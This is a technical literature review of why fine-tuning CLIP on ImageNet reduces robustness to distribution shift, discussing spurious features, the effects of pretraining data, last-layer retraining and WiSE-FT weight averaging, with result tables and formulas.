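Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) argue in *StarFT* that fine-tuned CLIP models lose robustness partly because they learn spurious features, and they propose a penalty to prevent this. Their method builds on FLYP and uses ImageNet captions such as "a photo of a [class]". To test for shortcuts, they evaluated the fine-tuned models on Waterbirds without training on it, using text descriptions of its two classes. The group with the lowest accuracy is usually birds shown against the other class's usual background.

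| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 25.9 | 87.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 27.1 | 85.6 |
| FLYP | 21.5 | 87.2 |
| StarFT | 40.2 | 90.1 |

FLYP lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.4 points, while standard fine-tuning raised it by 1.2. Standard fine-tuning loses more accuracy than FLYP on the shifted ImageNet datasets, so these results don't connect those losses to backgrounds. Zero-shot scores also vary greatly between experiments. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP classified 70.1% of waterbirds on land correctly, its lowest score for any group. That is 44 points higher than the other paper's zero-shot result, a difference ten times as large as FLYP's loss, probably because the papers used different models or class descriptions.

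#### How the penalty works

Kim and colleagues asked a language model to list possible spurious correlations, which gave them "background", "texture" and "resolution", and then to suggest descriptions of each. In the main version, they add background descriptions to the class captions, producing texts such as "a photo of a [class] on the beach". Let xᵢ be the vector of image i, sⱼ the vector of such a text for image j, and τ the temperature. For every text whose class differs from the image's own, the model computes

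qᵢ(j) = exp(xᵢ · sⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(xᵢ · sₘ / τ)

where the sum covers all texts m from other classes. This gives the relative likelihood of each wrong class with its background. The original zero-shot model gives a corresponding distribution q̃ᵢ, and the penalty is the average KL divergence between them:

L_Star = (1/N) Σᵢ KL(q̃ᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

The total loss is FLYP's contrastive loss plus λ · L_Star, with λ starting at 0.5 and falling during training. Leaving the image's own class out of L_Star lets the model keep learning to recognise it. The penalty discourages fine-tuning from changing how an image compares with wrong classes on various backgrounds. It doesn't train the model to ignore backgrounds, so it can't directly remove a shortcut that zero-shot CLIP already uses.

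#### What the gains show

StarFT has much higher average accuracy than FLYP and standard fine-tuning on the shifted datasets ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A.

| Method | ViT-B/16: ImageNet | ViT-B/16: shifted | ViT-L/14: ImageNet | ViT-L/14: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 84.7 | 65.2 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 | 86.2 | 72.8 |
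| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 | 86.4 | 76.1 |

The zero-shot and standard fine-tuning averages for ViT-L/14 are identical to those of Morelli and colleagues, so the two papers' measurements of the 6.8-point loss are probably not independent.

To find out which part of the penalty matters, Kim and colleagues varied the added words, without the masking or the gradual reduction of λ. On ViT-B/16, FLYP alone averaged 60.6% on the shifted datasets. Adding the penalty raised this to 63.2% with ordinary class captions, 63.8% with random words, and 64.2% with background descriptions. Random words thus gave 3.2 of the 3.6 points gained with background descriptions, so most of the improvement seems to come from keeping the model's responses to text close to the original ones, as in Nam and colleagues' work with random strings.

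Plain class captions lowered ImageNet accuracy from 82.6% to 80.4%, while accuracy with background descriptions was 82.7%. But random words did almost as well, at 82.3%. The 14-point gain over zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds is better evidence that StarFT reduces reliance on backgrounds, though the comparison with random words covers only ImageNet and its shifted datasets. StarFT may therefore improve robustness to backgrounds and to drawings for partly different reasons.

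### CLIP's own shortcuts

The usual explanation assumes only that zero-shot CLIP relies less on shortcuts than a probe trained on ImageNet, not that CLIP uses none. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* found that the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP on waterbirds fell from 88.3% against water backgrounds to 70.1% against land, while its accuracy on landbirds fell from 99.1% against land to 90.5% against water.

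Zero-shot CLIP also uses the carton watermark. Adding it raised carton accuracy by 12 to 16 points in the versions that Li and colleagues tested. They found many watermarked cartons in LAION, the training data for some of these versions. However, the watermark raised the average predicted probability of "carton" across all images by only 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.19 to 0.49 for the fine-tuned and linear-probed SWAG models. CLIP seems to use the watermark mainly to choose between plausible labels, and rarely to label unrelated images as cartons.

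*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang et al., 2024) introduces CounterAnimals, a dataset built specifically to test CLIP. It divides natural photographs of animals into a "common" group and a "counter" group with different backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) re-examines the results and finds that every CLIP model in the original comparison was more than 5 points less accurate on the counter group than on the common group.

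The background may not be the main reason for the gap. When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* isolated the animals with masks before classifying them, the gap hardly changed for some models. It stayed near 10 points for one ViT-L/14 and near 6 for one ViT-H/14, so the two groups must differ in other ways. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by hiding different regions of the images and measuring how CLIP's predictions change. It attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, animal size and confusion between similar species.

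This problem could also affect the ImageNet tests. Photographs with unusual backgrounds often differ from ordinary ones in several respects, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which difference matters. CLIP also has shortcuts of its own, which complicate any comparison with a probe. Radford and colleagues' caution implies that a probe could lose accuracy by no longer relying on those shortcuts.

### What retraining the last layer can change

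If a linear probe loses robustness because its head uses shortcuts, a better head on the same features should restore that robustness. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed freezing a trained network and refitting only its last layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

Li and colleagues tested last-layer retraining on UrbanCars, a synthetic task in which both the background and a nearby object match the type of car in 95% of training images. On images where neither cue matched, an ordinary network was 28% accurate. Retraining its last layer on balanced data raised this to 45%, while training a whole network on balanced data gave 65%. So the last layer caused some of the reliance on shortcuts, but the features limited how much retraining it could help. When the researchers balanced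 only the backgrounds, the retrained layer relied less on backgrounds but slightly more on the nearby object.

On ImageNet itself, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues refitted the heads of five networks using the 100 training images with the weakest cues from each of their 357 classes. This narrowed the accuracy gap between images with and without cues by 10 to 20 points, to less than 5, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Using 100 random images per class didn't help. The features already held enough information to recognise an otter on land, but the original heads relied too heavily on water as a cue.

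Li and colleagues also retrained the last layer of a frozen ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with one cue altered at a time. Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains separate heads on images with random watermarks, changed textures, swapped backgrounds and no alterations. Another layer estimates which kind of change an image contains and weights the heads accordingly.

| Training images for the last layer | ImageNet accuracy | Watermark loss | Background loss | Drop on ImageNet-R |
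|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4 | 25.4 | 5.2 | 56.2 |
| Random watermarks | 76.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 56.2 |
| Changed textures | 75.9 | 25.9 | 5.7 | 53.2 |
| Swapped backgrounds | 76.0 | 25.0 | 4.7 | 54.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 54.9 |

Replacing the head removed most of the loss from the watermark and about a quarter of the loss from the background, but barely changed the drop on ImageNet-R. So most of this network's difficulty with renditions doesn't come from its head relying too much on these three cues. The result might differ for CLIP, because its frozen features already represent renditions well.

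Results from a stronger encoder give a rough idea of how much such cues might lower accuracy. Li and colleagues applied Last Layer Ensemble to the SWAG ViT-B/16 after end-to-end fine-tuning. The table compares the gains from this method with the losses that Radford and colleagues measured when they replaced CLIP's zero-shot head with a linear probe. The ImageNet-R gain is the amount by which the drop in accuracy shrank.

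| Test set | SWAG: gain from the new last layers | CLIP: loss from the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| ObjectNet | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Average | 0.9 | 3.3 |

On average, the gains are a little over a quarter of CLIP's losses. This fraction could underestimate the effect of shortcuts, because the new heads addressed only three kinds of cue and still relied somewhat on all of them. The background loss, for example, fell only from 4.4 to 3.2 points. The fraction could also overestimate the effect on ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, since training on images with altered textures may teach a head something useful about drawings. CLIP's head may have more room to improve than SWAG's, so shortcuts could play a larger role in CLIP's losses than estimated here, but none of these tests has shown that they do.

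## Experiments that change the pretraining or fine-tuning data

Tests for shortcuts cover only the cues that someone thought to look for. Another approach is to change the training images and measure how robustness changes. Knowing which pretraining images made CLIP robust gives us a better idea of what a head trained on ImageNet could have lost.

### Images, captions or loss function

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five differences between CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet classifier as possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of captions in training, the prompts that define the zero-shot head, and the contrastive loss, which matches images with texts instead of predicting a class.

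The number of images was the easiest factor to rule out, because earlier work had found that training on random subsets of a dataset lowers accuracy but does not change effective robustness.

To separate the effect of captions from that of images, Fang and colleagues needed photographs with both captions and class labels. ImageNet's standard release has no captions, but many of its photographs came from Flickr, and an older release lists their web addresses. They used the addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images, and named the resulting dataset ImageNet-Captions. The text contains the class name for 94% of these images.

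They trained a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on these images and captions, and trained the same image encoder, with a linear head, to predict the class labels. On most shifted datasets, the two kinds of model followed roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the shifted dataset, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The best caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet Sketch.

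Those accuracies are low, so the comparison might not hold for more accurate models. However, CLIP-style training on all of ImageNet, with captions made from class names, reached 76.6% accuracy and was still no more robust than ordinary training. Starting with OpenAI's text encoder, trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy on ImageNet-Captions but did not raise effective robustness.

Prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain CLIP's effective robustness either. Across more than a hundred prompt wordings, effective robustness rose only when ImageNet accuracy fell. Mixing CLIP with a random classifier also raised effective robustness while lowering ImageNet accuracy. Several contrastive methods that learn from images alone gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet.

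Changing the training images did affect robustness. Fang and colleagues trained an encoder on the Flickr photographs in YFCC-15M without their captions, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted datasets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness.

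The second stage is relevant to fine-tuning because it trained all the weights on class labels with an ordinary classification loss. The model was still more robust than models trained on ImageNet. Training a classifier on labels therefore doesn't remove robustness by itself, and the choice of labelled images seems to matter more. But this model, with 36% accuracy, had much less robustness to lose than OpenAI's CLIP.

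#### When the loss function matters

In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) found that the loss function mattered more. They trained some models with CLIP's contrastive loss and others to predict class labels, which they obtained by searching the captions for class names. The label-trained models were sometimes more robust than the contrastive ones when trained on LAION images, but always less robust when trained on YFCC. So neither loss produces more robust models in general, and a result from one training dataset may not hold on another.

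To compare models with higher accuracy, they built CaptionNet, a set of training collections for 100 ImageNet classes that includes more than 50,000 newly labelled images. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A, using only these 100 classes.

| Training images | Number | Contrastive loss: ImageNet | Contrastive loss: shifted | Class labels: ImageNet | Class labels: shifted |
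|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 124,000 | 57.4 | 21.7 | 80.1 | 33.3 |
| ImageNet and OpenImages | 259,000 | 57.5 | 25.1 | 83.4 | 39.5 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | 499,000 | 63.7 | 25.4 | 77.3 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet and LAION | 578,000 | 58.3 | 31.7 | 81.1 | 43.8 |
| ImageNet, OpenImages and LAION | 713,000 | 53.0 | 29.6 | 83.3 | 54.6 |

When models were trained with class labels, adding OpenImages and LAION raised ImageNet accuracy by only 3.2 points but raised accuracy on the shifted datasets by 21.3 points. Every model in the table trained on ImageNet photographs, so a model can learn from them and still be much more robust if it also learns from other images. The extra images could help by making the shortcuts that work on ImageNet less reliable or by showing the objects in new styles, but these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

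When Feuer and colleagues instead added about 4 million YFCC images labelled with any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, accuracy on the shifted datasets fell to 17.9% for the label-trained model but rose to 32.7% for the contrastive one. They also found that label-trained models were much more sensitive to wrong labels than contrastive models.

The source of the images affected robustness even when the loss was the same. Two contrastive models, each trained on about 14 million images, scored 74.1% and 75.1% on the 100 ImageNet classes. On the shifted sets, the model trained on LAION averaged 52.3%, while the one trained on YFCC averaged 42.7%.

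### Pretraining images that resemble the test sets

Web collections might make models robust simply because they contain images similar to the test images. LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, has near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed these close matches from LAION and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. The remaining LAION images were no closer to the test set than ImageNet's training images are.

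They started with about 200 million LAION images, after removing duplicates within the collection, and added ImageNet's training images. They then trained a ViT-B/32 on each version:

| Close matches removed for | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test set | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
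| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Retraining CLIP without the closest matches to ImageNet Sketch lowered its accuracy on that dataset by 5.4 points. It still scored about 30 points higher than an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, which would score about 14%. Accuracy on ObjectNet hardly changed in any retrained version.

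But this pruning left many drawings in the training data. It removed a sketch of a dog that closely resembled a test image, but not a painting of a dog or sketches of other things. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by several of the same researchers, estimates that at least 6.4% of the images left after pruning for all six test sets were renditions.

#### Removing renditions altogether

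For that follow-up, the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases, mainly according to whether they preserved fine texture. They used most of these labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest of LAION. They kept only the most confident predictions, which gave them 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). They also cleaned the test sets, because some supposed renditions were ordinary photographs and some supposed photographs were renditions.

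They then trained CLIP models on different mixtures, each containing the same number of images. The accuracies below are averages over cleaned test sets from ImageNet, its variants and DomainNet.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
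| 41 million natural images and 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as a model trained on random LAION images, but slightly more accurate on natural images. On most individual rendition sets, the ratio of the two accuracies was about 0.4 at every training size from 4 million to 57 million images. CLIP's accuracy on renditions therefore depends heavily on training on renditions, though not on training on near-copies of the test images.

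#### How knowledge of one style transfers to another

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, studied how CLIP can recognise a sketch of an object that it has seen only in other styles. They trained small CLIP models on ImageNet-Captions and DomainNet photographs, then added clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings or sketches from DomainNet. They tested every model on sketches of classes held out from most of the sketch training data:

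| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on the held-out sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| Four other styles | 30.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Other styles and sketches that include the held-out classes | 44.3 |

Adding four other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, even though the model was not trained on any DomainNet sketches. Adding sketches of some DomainNet classes then lowered that accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes that had sketches in the training data. When they used sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose by 8.8 points, which supports this explanation.

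The same could happen in a linear probe. ImageNet has a "comic book" class, for example, so a probe might learn to associate drawings with comic books and then misclassify a drawing of a lighthouse. Poor coverage of drawings would cause this shortcut. None of these studies checked whether CLIP's probe makes this kind of error.

Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures. More varied styles made these classifiers more robust too, but CLIP was consistently better. They suggest that richer captions explain the difference. The images seem to have the largest effect, but the captions may also contribute.

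### What a head trained on ImageNet could lose

According to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, about 14% of the LAION images are renditions, compared with 1.2% of ImageNet's training images. This difference makes it more plausible that a head fitted to ImageNet drops features that matter mainly for drawings, which would lower accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch even if the model learned no new shortcut.

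StarFT's results also fit this idea. Most of the improvement came from keeping the model's responses to text close to its original ones, even when the text was random words.

However, it doesn't explain all of the probe's losses. ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch account for 57% of the original probe's combined losses on the four datasets where it did worse. The rest comes from ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, so it must have another cause.

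CLIP trained on LAION-Natural, which contains only natural photographs, was about as robust on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION images. Something about the web photographs themselves must produce this robustness. They may show objects from more angles and against more backgrounds than ImageNet does. If so, a new head could lose coverage of unusual photographs as well as drawings. It could also learn ImageNet's typical backgrounds as shortcuts. Separating these possibilities would require varying the poses and backgrounds in the pretraining photographs, as this experiment varied the styles.

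The LAION-Natural models allow a simpler test. They learned relatively little about renditions, so if an ordinary CLIP probe's loss on ImageNet-R comes from discarding such knowledge, a probe on one of these encoders should lose much less there and about the same amount on ObjectNet. None of the studies here made this comparison.

### How much robustness remains after fine-tuning

The pretraining data also affect how much CLIP loses when researchers fine-tune it on ImageNet. For *Interpreting CLIP*, the researchers trained all the weights of models pretrained on six collections, using the same ten-epoch recipe and a learning rate of 3·10⁻⁵. They fitted the baseline to average accuracy on the five shifted datasets:

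logit(acc_shift) ≈ 0.76 · logit(acc_ImageNet) − 1.49

The table applies this line to their rounded accuracies. CC-12M is a collection of about 12 million captioned web images, and DataComp is a larger, filtered one.

| Encoder and pretraining data | ImageNet before → after | Shifted before → after | Effective robustness before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 75 → 85 | 72 → 67 | 38 → 21 |
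| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 73 → 84 | 64 → 64 | 32 → 20 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 74 → 84 | 66 → 66 | 33 → 22 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 79 → 85 | 76 → 71 | 38 → 25 |
| ResNet-50, OpenAI | 60 → 76 | 44 → 43 | 21 → 8 |
| ResNet-50, CC-12M | 36 → 69 | 27 → 36 | 14 → 7 |
| ResNet-50, YFCC-15M | 32 → 69 | 18 → 30 | 7 → 1 |

Effective robustness fell in every case, but the four larger models kept more than half of it. Shifted accuracy fell by 5 points for the OpenAI and DataComp versions of ViT-L/14 and stayed flat for the two LAION versions. The OpenAI and DataComp models also started with higher shifted accuracy, so they had more accuracy to lose. The YFCC model gained 12 points of shifted accuracy but ended up with almost exactly the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary ResNet-50.

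#### What changed inside the models

The researchers also compared the features of robust and ordinary models. Many robust zero-shot models had outlier features, meaning that a few numbers in the image vector were far larger than the rest, but none of the ordinary models did. The researchers measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised values, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when there are extreme values. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removed the outlier features. In a ViT-L/14 trained with CoCa, a related image-text method, it lowered kurtosis from 15.5 to 4.6.

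Outlier features can't be necessary for robustness, because the fine-tuned models lost them but kept much of their effective robustness. They also can't explain why a linear probe loses robustness, because its encoder is frozen, so its features and their kurtosis stay the same.

The researchers also examined the direction in feature space that contributed most to the class scores. In OpenAI's zero-shot vision transformers, this direction responded most clearly to textures such as "meshed" and "perforated". After fine-tuning, it responded to a martial arts gym in one model and a tennis court in another. A model could plausibly use a tennis court in the background as a shortcut for recognizing a racket. But this result covers only one direction in each model, and the researchers did not test whether that direction caused any errors.

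Zero-shot CLIP models also represented more distinct concepts than fine-tuned models. But the number of concepts does not seem to determine robustness, because some models trained on ImageNet-Captions represented many concepts and were not robust.

### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Hwang and colleagues' ImageNet-RIB benchmark varies both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data. Its eight datasets are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch, ObjectNet and three sets of digitally altered ImageNet images. For each dataset in turn, a model is fine-tuned on it and tested on the other seven. The score is the change in accuracy averaged over all of these tests, so it measures the change in accuracy on shifted datasets rather than effective robustness.

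A ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B averaged 61.5% accuracy on the eight datasets before this fine-tuning. End-to-end fine-tuning lowered its score on the datasets it had not trained on by an average of 38.1 points. The OpenAI version lost 38.0 points, while the model pretrained only on ImageNet started at 42.7% and improved slightly.

Most of these models, including both CLIP models, had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet before the benchmark, so the scores measure the effect of a second round of fine-tuning, not the effect of replacing the zero-shot head through ImageNet training. Hwang and colleagues also ran the benchmark on CLIP models with their original zero-shot heads, and the losses were again large. For ViT-B/32, they grew with the amount of pretraining data, from 7.3 points for LAION-100M to 23.8 for LAION-400M and 33.0 for LAION-2B. Andreassen and colleagues, by contrast, found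 that more pretraining data raised the peak of effective robustness during fine-tuning.

The size of the collapse depends strongly on the training settings. The LAION-2B model lost 38.1 points in the main experiments, which used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, but only 4.8 points with the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001. Hwang and colleagues report that LAION-2B and OpenAI's data were still the two least robust choices for this encoder. But the smaller loss would leave the LAION-2B model at about 57%, and the ImageNet-only model would have to gain 14 points to match it. The claim that large pretraining datasets lead to worse models after fine-tuning therefore holds much more clearly under the original settings.

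#### Smaller samples of ImageNet

Some of the benchmark's fine-tuning sets contain drawings or altered images, which might have caused the collapse. To test this, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The LAION-2B model lost 32.5 points on ImageNet-R, 20.7 on ObjectNet and 16.2 on ImageNetV2. The ImageNet-only model improved on all three.

Learning new shortcuts is unlikely to explain these losses. The LAION-2B model had already trained on 1.28 million photographs from the same collection, so the validation images should contain few cues that were not in those photographs. Memorising the validation images doesn't explain the difference between models either, because a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K also reached 99.9% accuracy on them but lost only 2.7 points on ImageNet-R and 0.5 on ObjectNet.

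In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a LAION-2B model, starting from its zero-shot head, on a few images per class from ImageNet's training set. Accuracy fell sharply on both ImageNet and the shifted datasets, and it fell further with smaller samples. Changing the learning rate or the number of epochs did not prevent this. In the usual CLIP experiment, which uses the full training set, ImageNet accuracy rises by many points, so this drop is probably a different problem from the trade-off seen there.

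Hwang and colleagues have not identified the cause of this robustness loss. The outputs of one layer in the vision transformer's sixth block changed especially strongly, but freezing that layer increased the LAION-2B model's average loss from 38.1 to 50.1 points. A linear probe on the same model, which leaves the encoder unchanged, lost only 2.0 points, so most of the damage comes from changing the encoder.

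## Methods that recover robustness and what they reveal

A linear probe leaves CLIP's features unchanged, and the original model's zero-shot head is still available. Wortsman and colleagues used this in WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), which averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. The averaged model is often more accurate on shifted datasets than either one, which helps narrow down the causes of the trade-off.

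### Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Let θ₀ be the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ the weights after ordinary fine-tuning. WiSE-FT uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where the mixing coefficient α runs from 0 (the zero-shot model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). It needs no further training.

For a linear probe, the two models differ only in their heads, W₀ and W₁. The averaged model's class scores are

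g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) · g(x)ᵀW₀ + α · g(x)ᵀW₁

so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two classifiers' scores. The scale of the heads now matters, because a larger W₀ has more influence on the average. Wortsman and colleagues therefore include CLIP's learned temperature in W₀.

The table gives their results for ViT-L/14@336px:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Averaged heads, α = 0.5 | Averaged heads, α = 0.7 | End-to-end | Averaged networks, α = 0.5 |
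|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 83.7 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 89.6 | 88.9 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 70.7 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 63.0 | 62.3 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 79.7 | 79.1 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

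At α = 0.5, the averaged head beats both the zero-shot head and the probe on all five shifted sets but is 1.5 points less accurate than the probe on ImageNet. At α = 0.7, it is only 0.2 points below the probe on ImageNet and at most 0.1 points below the zero-shot head on any shifted set.

The averaged head is a single linear layer on the same frozen features, so the trade-off is avoidable with these features. Training the probe could have produced this head, but the training loss measures only how well a head fits ImageNet, where the averaged head and the trained probe are almost equally accurate.

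Averaging also works with very little training data. A probe trained on 16 images per class had lowered ViT-B/16's ImageNet-R accuracy by 15.5 points. When Wortsman and colleagues averaged the zero-shot head with a linear classifier trained on the same number of images per class, the result scored 73.0% on ImageNet and 77.6% on ImageNet-R, compared with 68.3% and 77.6% for their zero-shot classifier. This supports the view that few-shot probes do badly mainly because they discard a good zero-shot head.

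Averaging the heads restores effective robustness less fully than accuracy. Measured against Andreassen and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2, effective robustness is 5.8 points for the zero-shot head, 0.3 for the probe and 2.8 for the averaged head at α = 0.5.

With end-to-end fine-tuning, averaging weights is no longer the same as averaging scores, because a deep network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points typically produces a network that performs no better than chance. WiSE-FT probably works because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and stays close enough to it that the networks on the straight line between θ₀ and θ₁ remain accurate. At α = 0.5, WiSE-FT raised accuracy over ordinary end-to-end fine-tuning by 8.3 points on the shifted datasets and 0.6 points on ImageNet. It also recovered all the accuracy lost on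 ImageNet-A, where changes to the encoder had caused most of the drop.

### Which head prevails when they disagree

Suppose that the zero-shot head prefers class a to class b by a margin of m₀, and the probe prefers b to a by a margin of m₁. The averaged head prefers a when

(1 − α)m₀ > αm₁

At α = 0.5, the head with the larger margin prevails. Here is an invented example with one error by each head:

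| Image | Class | Zero-shot score | Probe score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a Norfolk terrier | Norfolk terrier | 5.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| | Norwich terrier | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Woodcut of a lighthouse | Lighthouse | 8.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| | Comic book | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.75 |

The zero-shot head narrowly chooses the wrong terrier breed, while the probe is right by a wide margin. On the woodcut, the probe is narrowly wrong and the zero-shot head is clearly right. The averaged head classifies both images correctly for any α between about 0.06 and 0.89.

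CLIP's real heads show a similar pattern. Wortsman and colleagues looked at images for which the probe and the zero-shot head predicted different classes and the averaged head's prediction matched one of them. It matched the probe's more often on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the zero-shot head's more often on most of the other shifted sets. The average gap between a head's highest and second-highest scores was larger for the probe on ImageNet and larger for the zero-shot head under shift. A difference in the heads' overall scale can't explain this reversal, because each head's scale is the same on every dataset.

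The probe's smaller margins under shift weakly suggest that its errors there come from too little evidence for any class. If the errors came mainly from strong shortcuts, we might expect them to have large margins. The support is weak because the margins are averaged over all images, including those the probe classifies correctly.

### Which explanations are consistent with the gain

The cow and camel models from the theory section show which explanations would let an averaged head outperform both of the heads it combines. In the table below, both heads give the main core feature the same weight, so averaging at α = 0.5 keeps that weight and halves the weight of any feature that only one head uses. In the last case, the zero-shot head has its own shortcut, which helped predict labels on its pretraining images but is noise on both datasets here.

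| Difference between the heads | ImageNet: zero-shot | ImageNet: average | ImageNet: probe | Shifted: zero-shot | Shifted: average | Shifted: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe adds a shortcut | 84.1 | 91.0 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| The probe drops a useful feature | 76.0 | 81.4 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 91.0 | 84.1 |
| The probe adds a shortcut and a weaker core feature | 84.1 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 84.1 | 86.6 | 84.1 |
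| Each head has its own shortcut | 76.0 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 76.0 | 79.3 | 76.0 |

Averaging improves on the probe's accuracy on shifted datasets in all four cases. So although WiSE-FT recovers much of the lost robustness, we can't infer from this whether the probe learned shortcuts or lost useful features.

CLIP's averaged head beats the zero-shot head on all five shifted sets. In the first two cases, the zero-shot head is already the best possible head for the shifted images, so averaging could only make it worse. Neither explanation is therefore enough by itself. The probe must also help under shift, either by using features that the zero-shot head underuses or by offsetting some of the zero-shot head's mistakes.

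### Different shortcuts or ordinary ensembling

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) propose in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models rely on different shortcuts, and that averaging the models weakens each shortcut. Their explanation is similar to the last case in the table.

One example is a brown dog on grass, in a task where the training images show cows on grass and camels with brown fur. One model uses shape and background, and scores the image 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. Another uses shape and fur, and scores it 0.4 for dog, 0 for cow and 0.6 for camel. Both choose the wrong class, but their average scores are 0.4 for dog and 0.3 each for cow and camel, so the combined model correctly chooses "dog".

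#### The theory and its test on coloured digits

In their theory, there are three classes and every feature predicts the label perfectly in training. Under shift, each spurious feature has a probability p of pointing to a random class instead. Suppose that a model uses two reliable features and three spurious ones. It fails if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, which has probability 2(p/3)³. It ties if two point to one wrong class and the third to the other, which has probability 6(p/3)³. Counting half of the ties as errors, its accuracy is

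1 − 5p³/27

Averaging two such models with no features in common gives

1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729

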